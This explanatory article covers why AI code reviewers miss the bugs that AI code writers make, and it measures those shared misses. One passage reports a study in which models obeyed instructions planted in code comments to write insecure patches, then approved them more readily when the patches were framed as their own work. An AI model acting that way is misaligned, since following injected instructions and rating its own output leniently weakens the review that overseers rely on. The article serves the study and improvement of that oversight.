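# Reducing shared errors between an AI that writes code and an AI that reviews it

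## Why an AI reviewer misses an AI writer's bugs

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a change to a program before it joins the shared code. Teams use review to catch defects the author missed and to spread knowledge of the code among their members. On platforms such as GitHub, the author submits a pull request, which contains the changed lines, a title and a description. One or more reviewers then accept it, reject it or send it back with comments on particular lines. At some companies, large language models now write most of these changes, and increasingly they review them as well. Review is less reliable at catching defects when both the writer and the reviewer are language models, because the reviewer is prone to overlook the same bugs that the writer is prone to make.

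### How a change gets written and reviewed

A coding agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that lets the model search a repository (a project's stored files and their history), edit files and run commands. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) use the term in this sense in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) also includes permissions and the interface through which people review the work, and argues that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in that system. Given a task, the agent finds the relevant files, makes an edit, often runs the existing tests, revises, and submits a pull request with a description of what it did. From here on, "writer" means the model that produces the change and "reviewer" means the model that judges it before anyone accepts it, each with its own prompt and tools.

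An AI reviewer gets at least the changed lines, and may also get the rest of the repository, the original task, the writer's description and the means to run the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave their reviewer a programming problem and the writer's draft, did not let it run anything, and asked for a finished program instead of comments. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, asked for a list of findings, each with a location, a description and a severity, and in some conditions withheld the original request. A reviewer that returns a rewritten program can fix a bug directly, but it can also break code that worked (a regression).

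*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company aimed to double its output and did not limit spending on AI tools, so its figures are probably near the high end. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests to open-source AI research repositories, which is presumably an undercount because AI use doesn't always leave a trace.

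*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at one large software company in which 56% of respondents thought keeping up with review had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% thought it had become easier. Developers who used AI to review did not report less difficulty. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reverted stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality has not collapsed, though reverts miss many defects. But about a third of pull requests there now get no human review, and the AI reviewer's misses matter much more for those because no human reviewer can catch them.

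*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection of code, concedes that a writer and reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. Its main remedy for missed defects is to require several reviewing agents, potentially running on different models, to agree. Whether that would work depends on why the blind spots are shared.

### A small bug and what a reviewer can do with it

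Suppose a firm hires out equipment and charges by the working day. The writer gets a one-sentence task: count the working days between the collection date and the return date. Under the firm's rule the collection day counts and the return day does not. The writer produces this:

```python
def working_days_between(start, end):
    count = 0
    day = start
    while day <= end:
        if day.weekday() < 5:
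            count += 1
        day += timedelta(days=1)
    return count
```

The loop uses `<=` where it should use `<`, so it wrongly counts the end date. Because the loop skips weekends, the bug shows only when the end date is a working day. For a hire from Monday 5 October to Friday 9 October 2026, the function returns five days when the firm should charge four. If the same hire ends on Saturday 10 October, the function correctly returns five.

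Zietsman (2026) ran some very small tests that suggest which bugs are hard for an AI reviewer to find. In the first, Claude, Anthropic's model, reviewed five functions with textbook boundary errors, such as an off-by-one error in pagination, and found every error in each of five runs. The next five functions broke conventions specific to a trade, such as how bond markets interpolate interest rates. Claude found three of these errors in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the interpolation error. In all five reviews, it raised a concern about sorting but judged the interpolation method correct. These results are only suggestive, because each test used just five functions and the experimenter planted the bugs.

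The working-days function could belong to either group. A reviewer that knows the firm's rule would see `<=` as a classic mistake, but without the rule, the code correctly implements a different meaning of "between". Both meanings are common. Excel's NETWORKDAYS function counts both end dates, while NumPy's busday_count leaves out the last one.

If the reviewer reports that the end date should not count, it has found the bug. If it reports nothing, the bug is a shared miss, meaning that the writer made it and the reviewer failed to report it. The reviewer might also raise a false alarm, which is a report of a fault in correct code. For example, it might say that `weekday() < 5` drops Fridays, when Python numbers Monday as 0 and Friday as 4. If the reviewer then changed the line to `< 6`, it would cause a regression, because the code would start charging for Saturdays.

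Recall and precision summarise such outcomes over many bugs. Suppose the writer produces ten functions with one bug each, and the reviewer posts eight comments, four of which identify real bugs. Recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds, is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Precision, the share of its comments that are right, is 4 out of 8, or 50%. Either is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. For example, a reviewer that objects to every line will miss nothing, but many of its comments will be wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more. In Song's experiment, which planted 150 errors across 30 short samples of code, tutorial and presentation script, the best-scoring reviewer had a recall of 38% and a precision of 29%. The precision figure is somewhat understated because comments on real defects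 that had not been planted also counted as false alarms.

Recall also depends on which bugs are counted. A reviewer may find nearly all the bugs in a textbook collection and still miss most of the bugs that a particular writer tends to make.

### Five causes of a shared miss

A model's weights, the numerical values set by training, determine how it interprets a phrase such as "working days between". If they favour the inclusive reading when the model writes code, a second copy will probably read the phrase the same way when it reviews, and will accept `<=` as correct. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. Solutions from one model failed on the same tests more often than solutions from different models did. When three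 solutions voted on each answer, sets from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and mixed sets achieved 44%. Song found a similar pattern in reviewing, where two sessions with the same model shared 52–62% of their findings and two different models shared 37–46%. Song's study is a single-author preprint, however, and Song could not check the same-model records against raw output. Nogueira and colleagues compare writers with writers, and Song compares reviewers with reviewers, so neither study tests whether a reviewer misses bugs that the same model wrote. That conclusion requires the further assumption, which is plausible, that a model is bad at spotting the mistakes it is inclined to make.

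A model from another company has different weights, but it may have learned from much of the same text. If most public web code that counts the days in a date range includes both the first and last day, models from several developers could learn to do the same. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, and lists overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible explanations. Neither paper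 studies code or isolates training data as the cause. Zietsman's last test is closer to code review. Four AI reviewers, two of them built on Anthropic models, examined a function that broke a rule of medical coding, and none of them caught the error in any of five runs.

The writer's own words can also pass the mistake to the reviewer. Suppose the writer describes the pull request as "counts working days from start to end, inclusive, as requested". A reviewer that compares the code with this description finds that they match. A reviewer that works in the same conversation as the writer sees the author's whole account: descriptions, commit messages, code comments and stated reasoning. Song's earlier preprint, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), argues that such material anchors the reviewer's judgement. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. When Song later recomputed the results, reviewing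 in a fresh session (a new conversation with none of the earlier exchange) beat same-conversation review by 1.5 points on a score that combines recall and precision, and the difference was not statistically significant.

An ambiguous specification can also cause a reviewer to miss a bug. The specification here, a description of what the code must do that exists independently of the code, uses the word "between" and doesn't mention end dates. Any reviewer working from it has to guess, whatever model it runs on. Ron and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they repeated a well-known 1986 experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people program the same missile-launch decision from one document. This time coding agents wrote the programs, in three languages, and the 48 versions that passed a screening test ran on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together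 on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Some failures came from a passage that didn't specify which of two ways of measuring an angle to use. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the document's rounding rule. Ambiguity can't explain all shared failures, though, because Nogueira and colleagues chose problems with precise specifications and failures still coincided.

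Some bugs are hard for everyone. The largest cluster of bugs in the agents' programs came from a geometry problem. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much bigger for a long flat triangle. The error appeared across several agents and all three languages. The pattern predates AI, since human programmers had also failed together in the original experiment, and a follow-up traced many of those failures to geometric computations. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, failures coincided even more on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. The working-days bug is easy to find in eight lines of code, but in a long function that also handles public holidays and time zones, a reviewer would have to trace the last pass of the loop for an end date that falls on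 a working day.

One missed bug is seldom enough to tell which cause was responsible. The four reviewers that passed the medical-coding error may all have lacked the rule, or it may be a rule that most careful human programmers would also miss. In Song's experiment, one review by the model that had generated the material and one by a different company's model together failed to find 65 of the 150 planted errors, but the count alone is not enough to tell why.

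### What separating the reviewer can reach

A team can separate the reviewer from the writer by giving it a different role, context, set of tools or model. The table shows how each of these changes could address each cause. Its entries are inferences from how the causes work, not measurements.

| Cause of the shared miss | Role: instructions to look for faults | Context: what the reviewer sees | Tools: running or analysing the code | A different model |
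|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Redirects attention, adds no knowledge | Helps if a document supplies the missing rule | Yes, if the writer did not shape the check | Yes, in part |
| Overlapping training data | Little | Helps if a document supplies the missing rule | Yes, on the same condition | Little |
| Writer's account | May add distrust, but the text stays in view | Yes, by leaving the account out | Yes, on the same condition | Little, if it gets the same account |
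| Ambiguous specification | May prompt a question about the end date | Only if a clearer document exists | Only if the expected answer comes from elsewhere | By luck, if it favours the other reading |
| Hard for everyone | A little, through closer reading | Little | Yes, where a suitable check exists | Little |

Changing the model is the most visible of these steps, but it mostly helps with the first row. Changing the reviewer's context helps most with the writer's account and the ambiguous task, but it cannot supply a rule that nobody wrote down. Tools apply most widely because a program's output does not depend on what any model finds plausible. For example, the function returns five when run on 5 and 9 October. That result exposes the bug only if somebody has established from the firm's rule that the answer should be four. A writer that misread "between" when it wrote the function will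 probably misread it again when it writes the test, so the test will expect five and pass.

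## Measuring how often both fail together

Because recall depends on which bugs are counted, a reviewer that misses half the bugs in a benchmark may miss a larger or smaller share of the bugs that a particular writer makes. A short formula gives the size of the difference. The theory behind it dates from decades before AI coding, when engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program.

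### The escape rate

Suppose each task gives the writer one opportunity to make one type of bug, x. Let w(x) be the chance that the writer makes the bug, and r(x) the chance that the reviewer misses a bug of that type when one is present. Assume for now that, within a type, the writer's and reviewer's mistakes are independent. The chance that the writer makes a bug of type x and the reviewer misses it is then w(x) × r(x).

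The escape rate is the average of this product over all tasks, E[wr], where E stands for an average that weights each type by how often it comes up. The covariance of two quantities is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so Cov(w, r) = E[wr] − E[w]E[r]. Rearranging gives:

escape rate = E[w]E[r] + Cov(w, r)

The product E[w]E[r] is the escape rate predicted by assuming that the writer and reviewer fail independently. The covariance is the correction to that prediction. It is positive if the reviewer tends to miss the types of bug that the writer tends to make, and negative if the reviewer tends to catch them.

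For example, suppose half the tasks involve splitting search results into pages and the other half involve counting the days between two dates.

| Type of bug | Writer makes it, w | Reviewer misses it, r | Bug escapes, w × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one error in pagination | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Wrong end date in a day count | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.144 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.074 |

A bug escapes in 7.4% of tasks, while multiplying the two averages predicts 5%. The difference is the covariance, 0.024. Since the writer makes a bug in 10% of tasks, 74% of its bugs survive review. This is the conditional miss rate, the share of a given writer's bugs that the reviewer fails to report.

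Suppose a different reviewer misses 80% of the pagination errors and 20% of the day-count errors. The escape rate falls to 2.6%, and the reviewer misses only 26% of the writer's bugs. A benchmark with equal numbers of each type would score both reviewers at 50%. They perform so differently on this writer's code because nine in ten of its bugs are day-count errors. The conditional miss rate is the reviewer's miss rate for each type of bug, weighted by the writer's mix of bugs. For the first reviewer, it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74.

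### When the reviewer reads the writer's reasoning

Within a type, the writer's and reviewer's mistakes may also be linked, because the reviewer may read the writer's account. Suppose the writer misreads "between" in some tasks and, only in those tasks, argues for counting the last day. The reviewer then becomes more likely to accept a wrong end date in the same tasks.

The law of total covariance adds a term for this. Let W be 1 if the writer makes the bug in a particular task and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be 1 if the reviewer would miss such a bug in that task and 0 if it wouldn't. The averages of W and M within a type are w(x) and r(x). Then:

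escape rate = E[w]E[r] + Cov(w, r) + E[Cov(W, M | x)]

The last term is the covariance within each type, averaged over types. If the reviewer's average miss rates in the example stay at 20% and 80%, but are 50% and 90% on tasks where the writer made the bug and argued for it, the within-type term is 0.012, the escape rate is 8.6%, and 86% of the writer's bugs survive.

The formula suggests what each way of separating the reviewer might achieve, although this extends the theory in a way its developers did not test. Withholding the writer's account mainly targets the within-type term. A new role, new tools or a different model would mainly change r(x), and the effect would depend on which values of r(x) changed. If better instructions cut the reviewer's miss rate on pagination from 20% to zero, its average miss rate on the benchmark would fall from 50% to 40%, but the escape rate would fall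 only from 7.4% to 7.2%. If a tool instead cut the miss rate on day counts from 80% to 60%, the benchmark average would improve by the same amount, but the escape rate would fall to 5.6%.

The division is only approximate. A confident description could raise r(x) itself by making a reviewer less careful about every change, and withholding a document that states the firm's rule would also raise it. The within-type term also depends on how finely someone sorts the bugs. If "day counts" covers both clear and ambiguous requests, the writer and reviewer will both tend to fail on the ambiguous ones, and the within-type term will be positive even if the reviewer never sees the writer's reasoning. Splitting the type in two would move the dependence between their failures into Cov(w, r) and leave the escape rate unchanged. The reviewer also has to see the code, whose variable names and structure carry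 some of the writer's interpretation.

### Diverse programs and diverse checks

The formula comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the outputs masks the errors of any one version. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the two models that explain why the method works less well than its inventors hoped.

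David Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985) treated writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that teams might write for the job. The difficulty of an input, θ(x), is the share of those programs that would fail on it. If two teams work without any contact, their programs fail independently on any particular input. But on an input drawn at random, the chance that both fail is E[θ]² + Var(θ). The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent across all inputs. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

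The effect can be very large when failures are rare. In an example from the review, a program has five possible inputs. One input accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the other four are rare and each make between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

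Littlewood and colleagues point out that nobody could estimate θ(x) for a new project, because it would take many separately written versions of the same program. This is much less of an obstacle with a language model, since a team can give it the same task a hundred times and count the failures. The assumption that versions fail independently on a given input is also more realistic for models. They call it an ideal that human teams might never reach, but two model sessions that share no text have little linking them besides the task and the weights.

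Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages, giving each method its own difficulty function. The chance that both programs fail becomes E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB), and the covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. They found a positive correlation in data from one experiment and a negative one in data from another, though the review describes the negative case as rather contrived. They also showed that two programs written with very different methods can do worse than two written with the better method, if the other method is bad enough. Similarly, a reviewer that differs greatly from the writer may still let more bugs through than a more similar one if it's weak overall.

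Both models assume that the teams exchange no information. Salako extends them to cases where the teams' work is interdependent or shares a common influence, which is closer to a reviewer reading the writer's reasoning.

Code review pairs a program with a check on it, not with a second program. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) covers this case. It gives each possible fault a probability of being in the program and a probability of being missed by a check. It shows that the expected number of surviving faults is the product of these two probabilities, summed over all possible faults, which is E[wr] in different notation. The paper also considers applying two checks in sequence. If the second repeats the first, it finds fewer of the remaining faults than independence would predict, because a fault that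 survived once is probably one that this kind of check is bad at finding.

To illustrate, they used data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had planted eight faults in each of two programs and had 27 students look for them by reading the code and 36 by running tests. From the share of students who missed each fault, the model gives the chance that two people would both miss a typical fault:

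| Who looks for the fault | Chance that all miss it |
|---|---|
| One code reader | 42.6% |
| One tester | 48.3% |
| Two code readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One code reader and one tester | 18.9% |

The mixed pair does best even though testing was the weaker method on its own. It also does better than the 20.6% expected if the two methods missed faults independently, because the two groups tended to miss different faults. Code readers missed 70% of the faults in a certain kind of label for train routes, while testers missed 29%. For all other faults, code readers missed 33% and testers 55%. Once Littlewood and colleagues sorted the faults into these two classes, almost no covariance remained within either class.

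However, the advantage of mixing methods depends on which faults are present. Label faults made up a quarter of the total. If they made up half, the model predicts that two testers would do very slightly better than a mixed pair (19.2% against 19.4%). The covariance was negative in one program and slightly positive in the other. The experiment used students as subjects and only 16 faults, so it shows that two kinds of check can complement each other, but not how much a particular pair will do so in practice.

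### What happened when coding agents repeated the 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson's experiment did the most to discredit the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote versions of the same program in Pascal without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the main run, but the versions still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This result put many engineers off N-version programming, but Littlewood and colleagues note in their 2001 review that the experiment also had a positive result. When Knight and Leveson formed every possible group of three versions and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

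In the repetition by Ron and colleagues, the programmers were 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, 27 made no errors at all in the main run, so all the failures came from the other 21. The results by language are striking:

| Programs | Number | Inputs on which two or more would fail if independent | Inputs on which two or more did fail |
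|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 48 | 115.4 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24.0 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |

There were only 429 such inputs in total, so any two languages must have had at least 409 of them in common. Writing the program in a different language barely changed where it failed. The ratio of observed to expected failures is much lower for all languages together than for any one language, but that is mainly because one bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, so its failures would often have coincided with another program's by chance.

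Changing the agent helped somewhat more. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs of failing programs from the same agent (65%), compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%). Failures had no positive correlation in 32% of pairs from different agents, compared with 12% of pairs from the same agent. None of the 11 programs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed. But each agent ran its own set of models, and Ron and colleagues generated only one program per combination, so it is unclear from their data whether the agent software, the model or luck made the difference.

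Ron and colleagues also took majority votes among all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The gain is real, but the averages overstate it, because the worst program contributes more than half of the 387. If programs with that average failure rate had failed independently, voting would have left fewer than one failure per million inputs. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, the same number as in each row of the table for a single language. This suggests that voting removed isolated errors, including nearly all of the worst program's, and left those that many programs shared, most of which came from the mistake about circles.

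### Which models fail alike

The repetition covered a single programming problem, but Nogueira and colleagues tested more broadly. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. If their failures were unrelated, they would share an average of 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 failed tests. If they fail the same three, the overlap is 2.1 tests more than expected, or 3.0 standard deviations. This score accounts for how many tests each program fails, so two bad programs don't look similar merely because both fail often.

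The average score, where zero means independent failures, was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. About two thirds of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. Pairs of programs from different models scored 0.36 lower on ordinary inputs and 0.78 lower on edge cases than pairs from the same model. The choice of language had a smaller effect. Varying the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution, made almost no difference (0.03). This suggests that rewording a model's instructions may do little to vary its mistakes, although these prompts were for writing code, not reviewing it.

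Which models a team combines matters more than whether they differ. The average score was 0.80 between OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.40 between Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two weaker models from different companies. Diversity did not make up for lower quality. A majority vote among several programs raised the share of problems solved only from 88% to 91%, and the most reliable pairing of models solved 97%, slightly less than the 98% GPT-OSS solved alone.

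Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that test results can hide a shared mistake. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its cells were arranged. An overlap score may therefore understate how alike two models' reasoning is. The study did not include the largest models available at the time and used short contest problems, so its figures may not hold for today's coding agents working in large repositories.

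Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer rather than how often both are wrong. In addition to the 71 models already described, Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Every pair did so more often than chance would predict for that pair. On this set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8.

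The stricter measure is the right one for a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the writer's. If the writer's function returns five days and the reviewer calculates three, both are wrong, but the disagreement still reveals a problem. If both get five, the reviewer misses the bug. Kim and colleagues also describe a measure by Goel and colleagues (2025), which likewise counts different wrong answers as disagreement and adjusts for how accurate the models are. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that choose the same wrong answer count as less similar if one barely preferred it and the other was sure of it.

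These studies disagree on whether better models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after accounting for developer and architecture, and they report that Goel and colleagues found the same. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. The studies used different tasks and measures, which may fully explain the disagreement. Some of the multiple-choice questions may also have wrong official answers, in which case accurate models would agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. Until someone tests strong models as reviewers of each other's code, it isn't safe to assume that shared misses will grow or shrink as models improve.

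### Measuring the conditional miss rate directly

A correlation between two writers is a reason to worry about review, but it doesn't measure what a reviewer misses. In the example with two types of bug, a second copy of the writer would make the same bug in 16.4% of the cases where the first copy did, compared with 10% by chance. That calculation uses only w(x), so the result is the same whether the reviewer misses 74% of the bugs or 26%.

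Writing and reviewing are also different tasks. A model that habitually writes `<=` in place of `<` may catch the error when it reviews the finished loop and works through an example. It may also miss a bug that it would never have written, because following someone else's 500-line change is harder than writing its own.

Kim and colleagues come a little closer to testing review with a simulation that uses one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The marking model accepts a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of nearly all models less accurate than the marking model, especially those from the same company. But the marking model never read the other model's answer or reasoning, so the simulation represents only a reviewer that solves the problem alone and then compares results.

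To measure the conditional miss rate directly, a team needs bugs that its own writer made. It can run the writer on realistic tasks and check the results against an oracle, which is anything used to judge whether a program's output is right, such as expected values or a trusted program. The writer must have had no influence on the oracle. Someone then works out what is wrong with each failing change. The reviewer gets those changes in the same form and with the same documents and descriptions as in normal use, mixed with correct changes so that false alarms also show up. A bug counts as found only if the reviewer identifies it, not if the reviewer objects to something else in the same file. If the writer made 40 bugs and the reviewer identified 14, the conditional miss rate is 26 out of 40, or 65%.

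This figure includes every source of dependence but doesn't separate them. Reviewing the same changes again without the writer's account would show how much the account contributes. Giving the reviewer another writer's bugs would show whether it does worse on the first writer's, but the other writer's bugs might be easier. If a second reviewer examines both sets and only the first does unusually badly on one writer's bugs, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. Repair rates for each pair of writer and reviewer provide similar evidence, though a repair also requires the reviewer to write a correct fix.

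It takes less work to plant bugs of known types, measure r(x) for each type, and weight the results by how often the writer makes each type. Littlewood and colleagues proposed this kind of calculation in 2000, because a particular fault may appear only once while a class of faults recurs from project to project. In the earlier example, the reviewer would miss 80% of planted day-count errors and 20% of planted bugs of the other type. Day-count errors made up 90% of the writer's bugs, so the estimate would be 74%. But a planted bug doesn't come with the reasoning that led the writer to it, so the estimate leaves out the within-type term. If the writer's account raised the true rate to 86%, this method would still give 74%.

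Both methods depend on knowing which bugs the writer makes. If the writer also wrote the tests used to identify bugs, any bug caused by the same misreading in both the code and the tests would go uncounted, and the conditional miss rate would look lower than it is. Bugs that users report after release can fill some of these gaps, but they can't provide a miss rate by themselves because the reviewer missed all of them.

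## Reviewing in a fresh session

The simplest way to separate a reviewer from a writer is to start a new conversation. A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone saves text and loads it again, so a fresh session starts without the writer's plans, failed attempts and justifications, even if the same model runs it. But the same model still has the same weights. If it took "between" to include the last day when it wrote a function to count the working days between two dates, it will probably read the word that way again when it reviews the function.

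### From the same reply to a new session

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text divided into labelled turns. User turns hold what a person or program sent, and assistant turns hold what the model produced. If a review continues the writer's conversation, the reviewer sees all the writer's reasoning, and the code is in an assistant turn, labelled as the model's own work. In a fresh session, the reviewer doesn't see that reasoning, and the code arrives in a user turn, as someone else's code would.

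Writing and review are least separate when the model writes the code and judges it in the same reply. A developer can instead ask for the review in a later turn. A coding agent can also start a sub-agent, a separate session that does one job and reports back. The sub-agent doesn't see the main conversation, but the model that wrote the code may have written its brief. Writing and review are most separate when a person or a script opens a new session with fixed instructions and the code.

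### Judging the same patch as one's own or as a stranger's

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the position of code in a conversation alone affects how a model rates it. They took issues that an older model had failed to solve from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote patches, and the benchmark's tests determined which patches worked. The models then rated the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale. In one format, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In another, the patch appeared as the model's earlier turn, and the user asked for a rating. In the baseline, the user proposed the patch in a new conversation.

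The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a reviewer rates two good patches 9 and 7, and two bad patches 3 and 2. All four pairs of good and bad patches are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If every rating rose by one point, the AUROC would still be 1, and a team could correct for the higher ratings by raising its pass mark. But if only the first bad patch's rating rose, from 3 to 8, that patch would outrank one of the good ones. The AUROC would fall to 0.75, and no pass mark would separate the two groups.

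The AUROC was 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. This means that, given a good and a bad patch, the model ranked them in the wrong order about 1, 8 and 11 times in 100, respectively. Ratings of bad patches rose more than ratings of good ones, so a higher pass mark would not have solved the problem. These figures appear to describe a single model's judgements, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that model was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. All ten models showed the bias in at least some tasks.

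Khullar and colleagues also planted code comments that instructed the writer to do something insecure, and kept the patches in which the writer complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

The bias mostly disappeared when a model rated code that another model had written, even if the conversation falsely presented the code as the rating model's own. In the correctness test, the AUROC for such code was 0.99 in both the same-reply and later-turn formats, so the wording of the request is unlikely to have caused the drop. Because the bias appears mainly when a model judges code it has just written, a team that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of examples could wrongly conclude that reviewing in the same conversation is harmless.

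Khullar and colleagues told a model in a new conversation either that it had written a patch or that another model had. Its average ratings in the two cases typically differed by no more than half a point, so hiding the author's identity from a fresh reviewer gains little. The researchers did not report the reverse test, in which a model that has just written some code is told that somebody else wrote it. They also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security risk of a patch, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

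The tests used short exchanges, not the long sessions in which agents now work, and none of the models tested is newer than August 2025. The baseline of 0.99 also suggests that the bad patches in this set were easy to recognise, so leniency could make the results much worse. Moving the code to a new conversation helps less if the reviewer can't recognise the bug in anyone's code.

Reviewing in a fresh session may also cost less than reviewing in the same conversation. *Cross-Context Review* puts a typical fresh review at about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with more than 50,000 in the session that produced the work. However, the same conversation is easy to set up, and the provider can reuse computation from text the model has already processed.

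### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own output over another model's. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model judges the same output differently depending on where it appears. If self-preference were strong for code, a fresh session would not remove it, because the code would still have the model's style. In a 2024 study cited by Khullar and colleagues, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to self-preference.

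However, a model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with a separate, trusted judgement of their quality. *Style, Not Self* (2026) addresses the same problem in code by asking other models to judge the same pairs of solutions to short Python problems. Without knowing who wrote what, Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini also chose Claude's solution 63% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 64% of the time. Much of the gap between Claude and the other two judges came from a preference for documentation. When only one solution had a docstring (a description of the function inside the code), Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. After the researchers normalised the code to remove surface differences, they found no significant self-preference.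 This is reassuring about fresh sessions, although choosing between two solutions is not the same as finding a bug in one.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied an effect closer to self-attribution bias. Tsui put the same error, usually a mathematical one, in the user's message in one test and in the model's own unfinished answer in another, then checked whether the model still reached the right result. The blind spot is the percentage by which the model's success rate falls when the error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. If a model recovers from 60 of 100 errors in the user's messages but only 21 of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

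Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% on average, so these models could correct many of the errors. Tsui also measured how the internal activity of two small models differed when an error was in a user's message rather than in the model's own answer. Shifting that activity towards the pattern for a user's message made the models correct more of the errors in their own answers, which is good evidence that where an error appears affects whether the model corrects it. The training data is a likely cause of the blind spot, since most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined contained hardly any examples of self-correction.

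In models trained to reason at length, the blind spot was small or even reversed. This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that more reasoning does not remove self-attribution bias, but the tests differed. Tsui planted errors and let the model continue to an answer, while Khullar and colleagues asked the model to judge a finished patch it had written. A reasoning model may be good at backing out of a mistaken calculation and still judge its own finished work too leniently.

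### The experiment with 150 planted errors

Song's experiment tested whether a fresh session finds more errors, not whether it gives fairer ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each: a factual error, a contradiction, a mismatch with the intended environment, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one error made a business-day calculator skip only Sundays and count Saturdays as working days.

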